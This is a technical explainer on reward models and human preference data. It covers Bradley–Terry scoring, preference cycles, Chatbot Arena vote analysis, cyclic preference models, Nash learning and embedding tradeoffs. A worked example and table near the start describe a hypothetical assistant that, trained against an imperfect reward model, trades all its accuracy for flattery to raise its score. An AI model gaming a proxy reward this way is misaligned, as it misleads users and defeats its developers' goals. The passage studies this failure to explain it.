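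Their explanation is geometric. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. If the imperfect and true rewards point in roughly similar directions, training on the imperfect one at first improves both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and has to move along it, which can still increase the imperfect reward while reducing the true one.

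Training against a reward model can at first increase the true reward and then reduce it. Let x be the effort an assistant spends on flattery and y the accuracy of its answers. Suppose each unit of accuracy takes two units of effort and the assistant has three units in total, so x + 2y can be at most 3. The true reward is y, but the reward model gives x + y. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the fastest way to increase x + y is to increase both equally, until they reach the limit at x = 1 and y = 1. From there the assistant can increase x + y only by giving up accuracy for flattery, and it ends at x = 3 and y = 0.

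| Stage of training | Flattery x | Accuracy y | Reward model's score | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the effort limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum score | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Stopping at the limit would have given the assistant a higher true reward than finishing training. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but it requires knowing the largest possible angle between the directions of the two rewards. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees. A developer who can't estimate the angle can't use the rule, and stopping early also gives up any improvement that further training would have brought.

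Karwowski and colleagues report that Leo Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they optimised language models against learned reward models. The fall was less steep when the reward models were larger and had more training data. That experiment used a known reward function in place of human judgment, so there was a correct score for the reward models to learn. If no score can faithfully represent a person's preferences, more data can reduce the estimation error, but some error will remain however much data we collect.

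## What happens when pairwise judgments form cycles?

If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Bradley–Terry scores can fail even without such a cycle, because they have to match the size of every majority as well as its direction. Majorities that are consistent with a ranking can still have sizes that no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce.

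### When exact Bradley–Terry scores exist

Write ℓ(a, b) for the log-odds of choosing a over b. Reversing the pair changes the sign, so ℓ(b, a) = −ℓ(a, b). Bradley–Terry scores r fit exactly if ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) for every pair that people have compared. The cycle sum of a loop is the total of the log-odds around it, which for the loop from A to B to C and back is

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A).

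Xing proves that exact scores exist if and only if every cycle sum is zero, provided that chains of comparisons link all the items and no choice is unanimous.

To prove one direction, suppose exact scores exist. The sum above then equals [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)]. Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. The scores cancel in the same way in longer loops.

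For the other direction, suppose every cycle sum is zero. We can then construct the scores.

1. Pick any item z and set r(z) = 0.
2. For every other item a, follow a chain of comparisons from a to z and let r(a) be the sum of the log-odds along it.
3. This sum doesn't depend on the chain. If two chains from a to z had different sums, going out along one and back along the other would make a closed loop with a nonzero total. (If the loop visits an item twice, we can split it into simpler loops, and at least one of them has a nonzero sum.)
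4. Now take any compared pair a and b. One way from a to z is to step to b first and then follow b's chain, so r(a) = ℓ(a, b) + r(b). This is the equation we wanted.

Similarly, a surveyor who measures the climb between pairs of towns can give every town an altitude only if the climbs and descents on every round trip cancel out.

### A consistent ranking is a weaker demand

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a score be higher for whichever response in a pair the majority prefers. They prove that, if no pair splits evenly, such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next.

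As with one annotator's ranking, we can rule out Condorcet cycles by checking only groups of three responses. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more members, starting with A, B and C. If a majority preferred C to A, those three would form a shorter cycle, and if a majority preferred A to C, we could leave out B to get a shorter cycle. The shortest cycle must therefore have three members. If there are no cycles of three, the majority preference is transitive, and we can score each response by counting how many others it beats.

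A Condorcet cycle always has a positive cycle sum, since every term in it is positive. But the cycle sum can be nonzero without a Condorcet cycle, as an example from Xing shows. The true ranking, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The log-odds are 1 unit for A over B, 1 unit for A over C and 5 units for B over C. If a unit is 0.1, 52.5% of people prefer A to B, 52.5% prefer A to C, and 62.2% prefer B to C. All three majorities agree with the true ranking, but the cycle sum is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 units, so no scores can reproduce these log-odds exactly.

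Training produces scores anyway. When the log-odds are small and all pairs are equally common, the fit is close to a least-squares fit. With C's score fixed at 0, the scores of A and B minimise

(r(A) − r(B) − 1)² + (r(A) − 1)² + (r(B) − 5)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2 and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4. The solution is r(A) = 8/3 and r(B) = 10/3. The fitted scores therefore rank B above A, although A is better and a majority prefers it.

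A result in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the reversal. If all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank items by their average win rate, as the Borda voting rule does. A wins 52.5% of its comparisons. B wins 47.5% against A but 62.2% against C, for an average of 54.9%. B ranks first because it beats C, a weak answer, more often than A does.

The reversal occurs only when the log-odds are fairly small. Xing finds that it persists with a unit of 0.4. With a unit of 1, A wins 73% of its comparisons on average and B wins 63%, so A gets the higher score. The scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If three-fifths of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally among the other pairs, the least-squares scores become 22/7 for A and 20/7 for B, which restores the right order even though no one's preferences have changed.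 Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on which responses were compared in its training data.

### What scores can carry and what they lose

We can split the log-odds in Xing's example into the differences between the fitted scores and whatever is left over.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Difference of fitted scores | Remainder |
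| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

The middle column necessarily sums to zero. The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each answer beats the next by the same amount.

This is a small case of the Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues brought to the study of rankings in 2011. It splits any set of log-odds into a part that scores can carry and a cyclic remainder. The remainder balances out at every item. A, for example, does 5/3 better against B than its score predicts and 5/3 worse against C, so raising or lowering A's score would not reduce the error. (If some pairs are more common than others, the balance takes account of how common each pair is.)

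The sums of squares of the two parts also add up to the sum of squares of the observed log-odds, which here is 1 + 25 + 1 = 27. The scores account for 56/3 of this total and the cyclic remainder for 25/3, or 31%.

Xing also calculates how much information is lost by discarding the remainder. For small log-odds, the best possible scores lose information equal to about one-eighth of the average squared remainder per comparison. With a unit of 0.1, the average squared remainder is 0.028 and the loss is 0.005 bits, whereas the outcome of a fair coin toss contains 1 bit. The loss is small in absolute terms because these choices are close to coin tosses. Knowing the true frequencies, instead of assuming an even split, provides only 0.016 bits per comparison, and the scores lose 31% of that.

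### Votes from Chatbot Arena

To measure the remainder in real data, Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. It takes 31 pairs to connect 32 models, and each of the other 43 closes a loop, so there are 43 independent cycle sums to check.

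Sampling noise makes cycle sums nonzero even when exact scores exist. To allow for this, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes, keeping the number of votes for each pair the same.

| | Cyclic share |
| --- | --- |
| Real votes | 4.2% |
| Simulated votes, average | 2.5% |
| Simulated votes, 95th percentile | 3.5% |

Noise alone would produce a share as large as the observed one less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). A second test, based on likelihoods, gave p = 0.007. So these votes probably contain cycles that no single score per model can represent.

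But they make predictions only slightly worse. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth rule predicts. Much of this loss is noise too, and after correcting for it Xing estimates a loss of 0.0013 bits, about the same as from predicting 50% for a pair that really splits 52 to 48.

The result is also somewhat fragile. It holds if the minimum is 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008) and barely holds at 50 (p = 0.046). Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens it to p = 0.06. When Xing divided the votes by topic, the excess was largest for coding, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but with so few votes per pair, even this could be chance (p = 0.088). The votes on mathematics showed no excess.

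Xing's explanation is that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. As Xing says, the votes don't establish this, because pooling many prompts and voters can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the voters are careful and half vote at random. The careful voters prefer A to B and B to C by log-odds of 2 each, and A to C by log-odds of 4, so scores can fit their preferences exactly. Adding the random voters reduces the majorities to 69%, 69% and 74%, or log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. The cycle sum is now 0.55 (0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05), although nobody disagrees about the ranking. The logistic formula may also be wrong. If voters' errors followed a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, most cycle sums would differ slightly from zero.

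This test gave each language model one score for all prompts. A reward model can score the same language model's answers differently on every prompt, so it might fit the votes better. The Arena result is good evidence that Bradley–Terry scores don't fit the pooled votes exactly, but it doesn't measure how well a reward model fits votes on individual responses.

### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

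Besides distorting the sizes of majorities, pooling judgments can produce a Condorcet cycle even when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally sized groups of annotators rank a brief answer, a detailed one and a friendly one.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

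Suppose three groups of equal size compare a brief, a detailed and a friendly answer. Groups 1 and 3 prefer brief to detailed, groups 1 and 2 prefer detailed to friendly, and groups 2 and 3 prefer friendly to brief, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The log-odds are 0.69 at every step around the loop, so the Hodge decomposition treats the whole pattern as cyclic and attributes none of it to differences in the answers' scores. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives the three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

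Most mixtures of opinion don't lead to a cycle. There are six ways to rank three answers, and Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. With more answers, there are more groups of three in which a cycle could occur.

Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The number of labelers can stay fixed, and three are enough. In the simplest version, each labeler independently picks one of the possible rankings of all n responses, with equal probability. The probability that the majorities contain a Condorcet cycle is then at least

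1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The case of three labelers shows why. Three responses form a cycle only if the labelers rank them in the rotating pattern above or its reverse, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle among all 300 responses is even lower, because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

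Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to labelers who tend to agree. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are. The constants now depend on these limits and on the number of labelers.

They conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences. That seems too strong, because in this model the cycles come from having few labelers. The chance that a random labeler ranks y above z works out as

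w(y) / (w(y) + w(z)),

where w is the weight, and this is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with log w as the score. If y has twice the weight of z, two-thirds of people prefer y. A panel of three will nonetheless favour z about 26% of the time, and a few such accidents can close a loop. A panel of 101 would almost never make that mistake. So for a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding labelers makes the cycles disappear and leaves frequencies that a reward model could represent perfectly. The theorem does show that the majorities of a small panel over thousands of responses will almost certainly be inconsistent somewhere. Whether a whole population's majorities are cyclic depends on how its opinions really divide, as with the brief, detailed and friendly answers, and the theorem doesn't address that.

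### Can one person's preferences be cyclic?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported the best-known evidence of cyclic choices in 1969. Participants chose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each of the others raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Some people took the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked much alike. The same people took the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, because the difference was plain, so their choices formed a cycle.

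Tversky picked his eight participants from a group of eighteen because a preliminary test suggested they would choose this way, so the experiment does not show how common such cycles are. Critics have also questioned whether it shows cycles at all. Each participant saw every pair many times and did not always choose the same gamble, so the evidence consists of frequencies. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a stricter statistical test, only one of the eight clearly violated transitivity.

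Michel Regenwetter and colleagues raised a different objection in 2011. A person's ranking may be consistent at every moment but vary from one moment to the next, which can produce Condorcet's paradox within one person. Someone who holds group 1's ranking a third of the time, group 2's a third and group 3's a third will prefer brief to detailed, detailed to friendly and friendly to brief, each two-thirds of the time.

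Choice frequencies can help tell such a mixture from a real cycle. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a loop, so if a person's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three frequencies around the loop add up to at most 2. The moody annotator's frequencies add up to exactly 2. Someone who chose each answer over the next 75% of the time would have a total of 2.25, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues found that nearly all the data they examined, including Tversky's, were compatible with a mixture.

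Munos and colleagues treat the question as unsettled, which seems fair. One person's judgments can form cycles, but the evidence that they often do is weak, and preference datasets with one comparison per pair can't add to it.

The same question applies to language models used as judges, which now produce much of developers' preference data. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that cycles are common when a language model judges responses on several objectives at once and, citing Tversky, attributes many cycles to merging those objectives into one judgment. A judge that always favours the response that is better on two of three criteria can produce a cycle for the same reason that a majority vote among three voters can. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains one model's inconsistent choices as draws from a mixture of several consistent rankings.

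### Models that can represent cycles

The most direct remedy is to compare responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. A pairwise preference model is a network that reads two responses together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing 100 responses with one another takes 4,950 runs of the network instead of 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that its estimate of how likely people are to prefer one response over the other can also depend on the order in which it reads them.

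Their alternative, the general preference model, gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest case, the vectors have two components. If the first response has the vector (a, b) and the second has (c, d), the log-odds of preferring the first are

ad − bc.

Swapping the responses in the formula reverses its sign. If both vectors have length 1, the formula gives the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first vector to the second, so each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle, in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. If every vector instead has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r₁ − r₂, which is the Bradley–Terry model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to an older generalisation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that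 allows cycles.

More complicated patterns need longer vectors made of several such pairs of components. The model computes a result for each pair and adds them up. Zhang and colleagues prove that n pairs are enough to reproduce any log-odds among n responses. One way is to reserve the ith pair for response i. In that pair, the first component is 1 for response i and 0 for every other response. The second component for each response j is half the log-odds of i over j. When we compare i with j, the ith and jth pairs each contribute half of the log-odds, and the other pairs contribute zero.

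So a faithful representation always exists if the vectors have enough components, and the network still needs to run only once per response. But a response's individual components mean nothing by themselves, because we can rotate all the two-component vectors by the same angle without changing any prediction. Unlike scores, the vectors also don't directly show which response is best, and in a cycle no response is best.

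A model that represents answers as vectors can have trouble representing both a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it. Suppose three poor answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. If the vectors have two components, the three poor answers must all lie within the half-turn ahead of the fourth. But vectors within a half-turn of each other can't form a cycle, because a cycle has to go all the way round. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding components only postpones the problem, since for any fixed number of components there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single answer.

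Huang and colleagues therefore model the two parts separately, much as the Hodge decomposition does. Their model's log-odds are the difference between two ordinary scores plus a cyclic term from a general preference model. An answer with a high enough score can win regardless of the cyclic term. In tests with artificial preferences that combined a cycle with a clear winner, their model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the general preference model.

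The split between the score and the cyclic term is unique only if the cyclic term averages to zero for every response, and training doesn't enforce this. The condition would hold if the vectors averaged to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term therefore included some of the ranking, so the score in such a model isn't a clean measure of overall quality.

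The gains on realistic data are small. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses in areas such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data, using two language models as a base. The last two rows show results for the better of two vector lengths.

| Preference model | Accuracy with Gemma 2B | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B |
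| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Scores plus cyclic term | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The general preference model did no better than plain scores on the larger base model. The combined model gained 0.85 points, but removing one of its design features could change its accuracy by 0.6 points in either direction, so the gain may not mean much. Zhang and colleagues had reported more consistent gains for the general preference model on the original RewardBench, and nearly perfect accuracy on artificial cycles, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model prefers a correct answer to incorrect ones, and such preferences are unlikely to be cyclic.

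Like scores, these models capture what people choose, which, as Xing notes, may not be what they would value on reflection.

### Choosing responses without scores

Once a developer has a preference model, a language model still needs something to aim for. With scores, it can maximise the average. In a cycle there is no best response, so Munos and colleagues turn to game theory. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies each produce a response to the same prompt, and each tries to have its response preferred. Training looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

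maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Any policy ties with itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee 1/2, which means people never prefer another policy to it more than half the time. A policy with this property is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it.

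For the brief, detailed and friendly answers, the equilibrium gives each a third of the time. If the majorities in a cycle of three differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning suits a divided population better than a reward model does. When the three groups are almost equal in size, a reward model gives one answer a slightly higher score, and maximising that score means always giving that answer. A tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which answer that is, but it barely changes the equilibrium probabilities.

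Nash learning doesn't always produce variety, however. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others. Otherwise, the policy always gives the winning response, however narrowly it wins. Kim and colleagues point out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, both reward-model training and Nash learning produce a policy that always gives that answer. In practice, developers penalise a policy for moving too far from the original language model, which reduces this effect.

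The two methods can also choose different winners when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, and three labelers rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Nash learning chooses it. Response 1 beats response 2 unanimously, which gives it a higher average win rate than response 3 (70% against 60%), so a reward model chooses response 1. It isn't obvious which choice is better, because a majority ranks response 3 first but everyone else ranks it last, while nobody ranks response 1 last.

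Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to Nash learning on similar grounds. It uses only the average win rate against an opponent, so it can't distinguish a response that some people love and others hate from one that everybody finds acceptable, or a policy that is reliably decent from one that usually wins but occasionally does serious harm.

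In a cycle, more support for a response can make the policy use it less. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so the policy gives each a probability of 1/3. If support for A over B rises to 70%, the margin between A and B doubles. C's probability rises to 1/2, and A's falls to 1/4. This happens because A's gain weakens B, the only response that most people prefer to C. Kim and colleagues list this failure, which does not occur with reward models, among the method's drawbacks.

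Training is also harder, because the objective changes as the opponent improves. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play, in which a policy competes against itself, may be unstable. It proposes a method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

How much this matters depends on how far the preferences are from having scores. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) approximate the preference between two responses as closely as possible by a sum of one term for each response, and measure the distance as the largest error over all pairs. They compare reward maximisation and Nash learning with a third method, which repeatedly replaces a response with another that people tend to prefer. All three methods include a penalty for departing from the original language model. If the distance is zero, all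 three produce the same policy. If it is small, Nash learning and the third method make nearly the same small correction to the policy that a reward model gives, and most of that correction is made by the second round of training.

Developers may still need these corrections even though the cyclic share in the Arena votes is small. That share is an average over pairs of models, whereas Koriyama and Liang's guarantee depends on the worst pair of responses. A few strongly cyclic preferences among otherwise orderly ones would hardly affect the average, but could still lead the methods to very different answers on the prompts where they occur.

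## Does a richer internal representation make a reward model more faithful?

Because a reward model scores embeddings, two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. In measurement terms, the network sorts responses into classes and assigns each class a score. A richer embedding merges fewer responses, which helps if people care about the differences it preserves. But it can also expose preference cycles that merging had hidden, and no score can fit a cycle. Researchers call this the representation–rationalizability tradeoff.

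### Which responses can share a class?

Scott and Suppes worked out which merges are harmless. Two items are perfect substitutes if swapping one for the other never changes an observed relation. A faithful map can give two items the same number only if they are perfect substitutes. To prove this for "at least as good as", suppose f(x) = f(y) and x ≽ z. Then f(x) ≥ f(z), so f(y) ≥ f(z), and therefore y ≽ z. The same argument works with the roles reversed.

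In a weak order, items are perfect substitutes if they are equally good. In a semiorder, they must also compare the same way with every other item. Two neighbouring cups of coffee may taste alike, but they are not perfect substitutes if only one of them is noticeably better than some third cup.

However, embeddings rarely merge two responses exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard language models almost surely give different texts different final embeddings. For any two different texts, the parameter settings that give them the same embedding form a set with zero volume. Random initial parameters fall outside this set with probability 1, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. The researchers also found no two texts with the same embedding in billions of comparisons on six models. Rounding a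 model's numbers to fewer bits can still give different texts the same embedding.

A reward model can't use every distinction in its embedding. If the embedding has 4,096 components, the final weighted sum has about 4,096 adjustable weights, far fewer than the number of possible responses. The sum also gives nearly equal scores to responses with nearly equal embeddings. The theory below simplifies this by treating two responses as either fully merged or fully separate, and by allowing any score for each class of merged responses.

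### A cycle that one bit can hide

In the earlier example of the brief, detailed and friendly answers, two-thirds of people prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to friendly, and two-thirds prefer friendly to brief. Suppose the embedding is a single bit that records whether an answer is long. The detailed answer gets a 1, and the other two get a 0.

The brief and friendly answers are now in one merged class, so they must tie, although two-thirds of people prefer the friendly one. The detailed answer wins a third of its comparisons with the brief answer and two-thirds of those with the friendly one, so it wins half of its comparisons with the class. Averaging over the class therefore makes every comparison an even split, which equal scores for all three answers fit perfectly.

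Adding a second bit for friendliness separates all three answers and shows a cycle sum of 3 log 2, or about 2.08, which no scores can fit. The best available scores are still equal, so the richer embedding reveals the conflict but doesn't change any predictions.

### Splitting the loss exactly

We can measure both problems in the same unit. For a pair of responses, let

- p be the share of people who prefer the first response;
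- m be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from this one;
- q be the share that the reward model predicts.

The cost of predicting q when the true share is p is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Its average over all pairs is the excess loss, meaning the training loss beyond what someone who knew every p would incur. The excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

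average D(p, q) = average D(p, m) + average D(m, q).

The first part, the embedding loss, comes from merging responses. The second, the agreement cost, comes from failing to fit scores to the merged preferences.

1. Write p log(p/q) as p log(p/m) + p log(m/q), and do the same for the terms with 1 − p.
2. The terms that compare p with m add up to D(p, m).
3. In the remaining terms, m and q depend only on the embeddings, so log(m/q) is the same for every pair in a group that the embedding can't tell apart. When we average over the group, we can therefore replace p with its average, m. This gives D(m, q).

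In the example, D(2/3, 1/2) is 0.082 bits. With one bit, the model has an embedding loss of 0.082 bits per comparison of different answers and no agreement cost. With two bits, it has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.082.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the same kind of split for every "proper" loss, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities. An ordinary forecaster can in principle remove the part that corresponds to agreement cost by recalibrating, which replaces each prediction q with m. A reward model generally can't do this, because its predictions have to come from differences between scores. Neither the forecaster nor the reward model can remove the embedding loss without keeping more information about the input.

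### What happens as the embedding gets richer

Suppose the embeddings are nested, so that each richer one keeps every distinction the previous one made, as when we add a bit to a code. The averages m then approximate the true shares p at least as well as before, and the embedding loss can't rise.

The agreement cost has a lower bound that depends on the cycles the embedding reveals. Take a loop of three classes whose pairs are equally common, and let C be the cycle sum of their merged log-odds. Scores cancel around the loop, so the errors in the predicted log-odds must add up to C. Three numbers that add up to C have an average square of at least C²/9. An error of t in the log-odds costs at least κt²/2, where κ is the smallest value that q(1 − q) can take. The agreement cost is therefore at least

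κC²/18.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards because the logistic curve flattens at extreme predictions, so without a limit on reward differences, κ could be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, restricting predictions to between 1/3 and 2/3 gives κ = 2/9 and a bound of 0.077 bits, close to the actual value of 0.082 bits.

Now consider cycles in the true preferences in which every majority exceeds one half by at least 2δ. After merging, such a cycle still has majorities at least δ above one half, unless averaging moves one of its three shares by more than δ. If e is the average squared difference between p and m, at most e/δ² of all pairs can move that far. So

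visible cycles ≥ strong cycles − 3e/δ²,

where both quantities are shares of random triples, with each cycle weighted by at most a quarter. A richer embedding reduces e, so the guaranteed minimum agreement cost rises.

This guarantee is loose. Suppose 10% of random triples form cycles in which every majority is at least 70%. The inequality then guarantees a visible cycle only if the typical difference between p and m is below about 0.9 percentage points.

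When a representation separates more responses, the lower bound has to rise, but the agreement cost itself can fall, because merging responses can create cycles as well as hide them. Suppose nine responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), have exact Bradley–Terry scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45, and an embedding merges them into the classes {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. A random member of the first class beats a random member of the second about 55% of the time. The second class beats the third, and the third beats the first, by about the same margin. The classes form a Condorcet cycle even though the scores fit preferences among the nine responses exactly. Separating the responses removes the cycle, so a cycle in merged data does not prove that people's preferences are cyclic.

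### Can a richer embedding make the total worse?

On a fixed set of preferences, a richer embedding can't raise the lowest achievable total, as long as the limits on reward differences don't tighten at the same time. Any earlier scores are still possible, because we can give newly separated responses the score they used to share. So if the agreement cost rises, it rises by no more than the embedding loss falls.

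The table shows the losses, in bits, under the best scores for each of three sets of preferences. In the second, the cycle is uneven because 80% of people prefer friendly to brief. In the third, 90% of people prefer one of two medical answers because it includes a warning.

| Preferences | Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even cycle | Merges brief and friendly | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |
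| Even cycle | Separates all three | 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Uneven cycle | Merges brief and friendly | 0.147 | 0 | 0.147 |
| Uneven cycle | Separates all three | 0 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Two medical answers | Merges both | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Two medical answers | Separates both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the uneven cycle, separating the answers creates an agreement cost but still improves the model by letting it score friendly higher than brief.

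### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Experiments on the tradeoff used one artificial dataset and three real ones. In the artificial data, several types of annotator compared a finite set of items. Each type's preferences combined a common ranking, a cyclic component that varied between types, and noise. The embedding was a random binary code, and keeping more or fewer of its bits produced nested embeddings.

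The real datasets were:

- Jester, which contains over 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes by 73,421 users on a scale from −10 to +10, according to the data repository mldata;
- Sushi, in which 5,000 people ranked types of sushi, with versions for 10 and 100 types, as PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014) records;
- MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbots' answers in conversations of several turns.

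The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences. They embedded the text of each joke, sushi name or answer with a sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a vector. They used two encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, on Jester and Sushi, and only the first on MT-Bench. For each embedding dimension, they grouped the items that shared an embedding and fitted one Bradley–Terry score per group.

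They repeated the analysis for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO implies a reward for each response, proportional to how much training has raised its log-probability.

As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all four datasets. Their total was often, but not always, lowest at an intermediate dimension, and the best dimension depended on the data.

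The two parts move in opposite directions, which supports the theory. The intermediate minimum needs another explanation, because the total can't rise when the groups are nested and the scores are the best possible. The fitting procedure, gradient descent with shrinking steps, may not have reached the best scores, or the groups may not have been nested on the real data. In the DPO analysis, the researchers averaged existing rewards within each group instead of fitting new ones, so the total could rise. When data is limited, a small embedding also has the advantage of basing each class's score on more comparisons.

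The encoders are also a poor stand-in for a reward model's own embedding. The name of a type of sushi contains little information about why people like it, and neither encoder was trained to predict these preferences.

### Why joint training may miss the best point

Developers usually train the embedding and the score together. On fixed data, joint training favours useful distinctions because they reduce the total loss. It may not settle how much detail to keep, however, because the data may change. If a developer trains a language model on the rewards and then collects comparisons of its new responses, high-reward responses become more common in the next round.

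The researchers model each round by multiplying a response's probability by an exponential function of its reward and rescaling. If the embedding stays the same, the change in its average squared error equals the covariance between a pair's squared error and the factor by which that pair's frequency changes. For example, suppose the squared error is 0.04 for 10% of pairs and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.004. If those 10% have high rewards and grow to 30% of pairs, the average rises to 0.012. A similar formula, with triples instead of pairs, gives the change in the frequency of cycles. Fitting the reward to the current data doesn't control either change.

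They also prove that this process can settle only if every response that still occurs has the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. This result depends on applying the exponential factor again in every round. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model, the process can settle while responses still have different rewards.

In a ten-round simulation on the artificial preferences, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both increased. The agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others.

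### Consistency by erasure

An embedding that maps every response to the same point is never counted as disagreeing with people's preferences, because every comparison becomes a tie. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the equivalent case for forecasts. If an event has a 90% chance in half of cases and a 10% chance in the other half, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

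For the two medical answers in the table, an embedding that fails to record the warning produces no cycles and no agreement cost, but the model can't learn to prefer the safer answer. People's preferences were already consistent, so merging the two answers removed no inconsistency. A low agreement cost is therefore evidence of a faithful score only if the embedding loss is also low.

One version of the theorem limits the damage by assuming that an embedding merges only similar texts and that people's valuations change smoothly with the number of edits between texts. The second assumption fails for the instructions "take this with ibuprofen" and "do not take this with ibuprofen", which differ by only two words.

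Compression can still be useful when it removes features that people, on reflection, don't care about. *Compression at a Cost* tests reward models with an information bottleneck, a training penalty on how much information the representation keeps. Compression eliminated all the spurious features the researchers tracked, but it also weakened features relevant to safety. The uncompressed models had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best compressed version.

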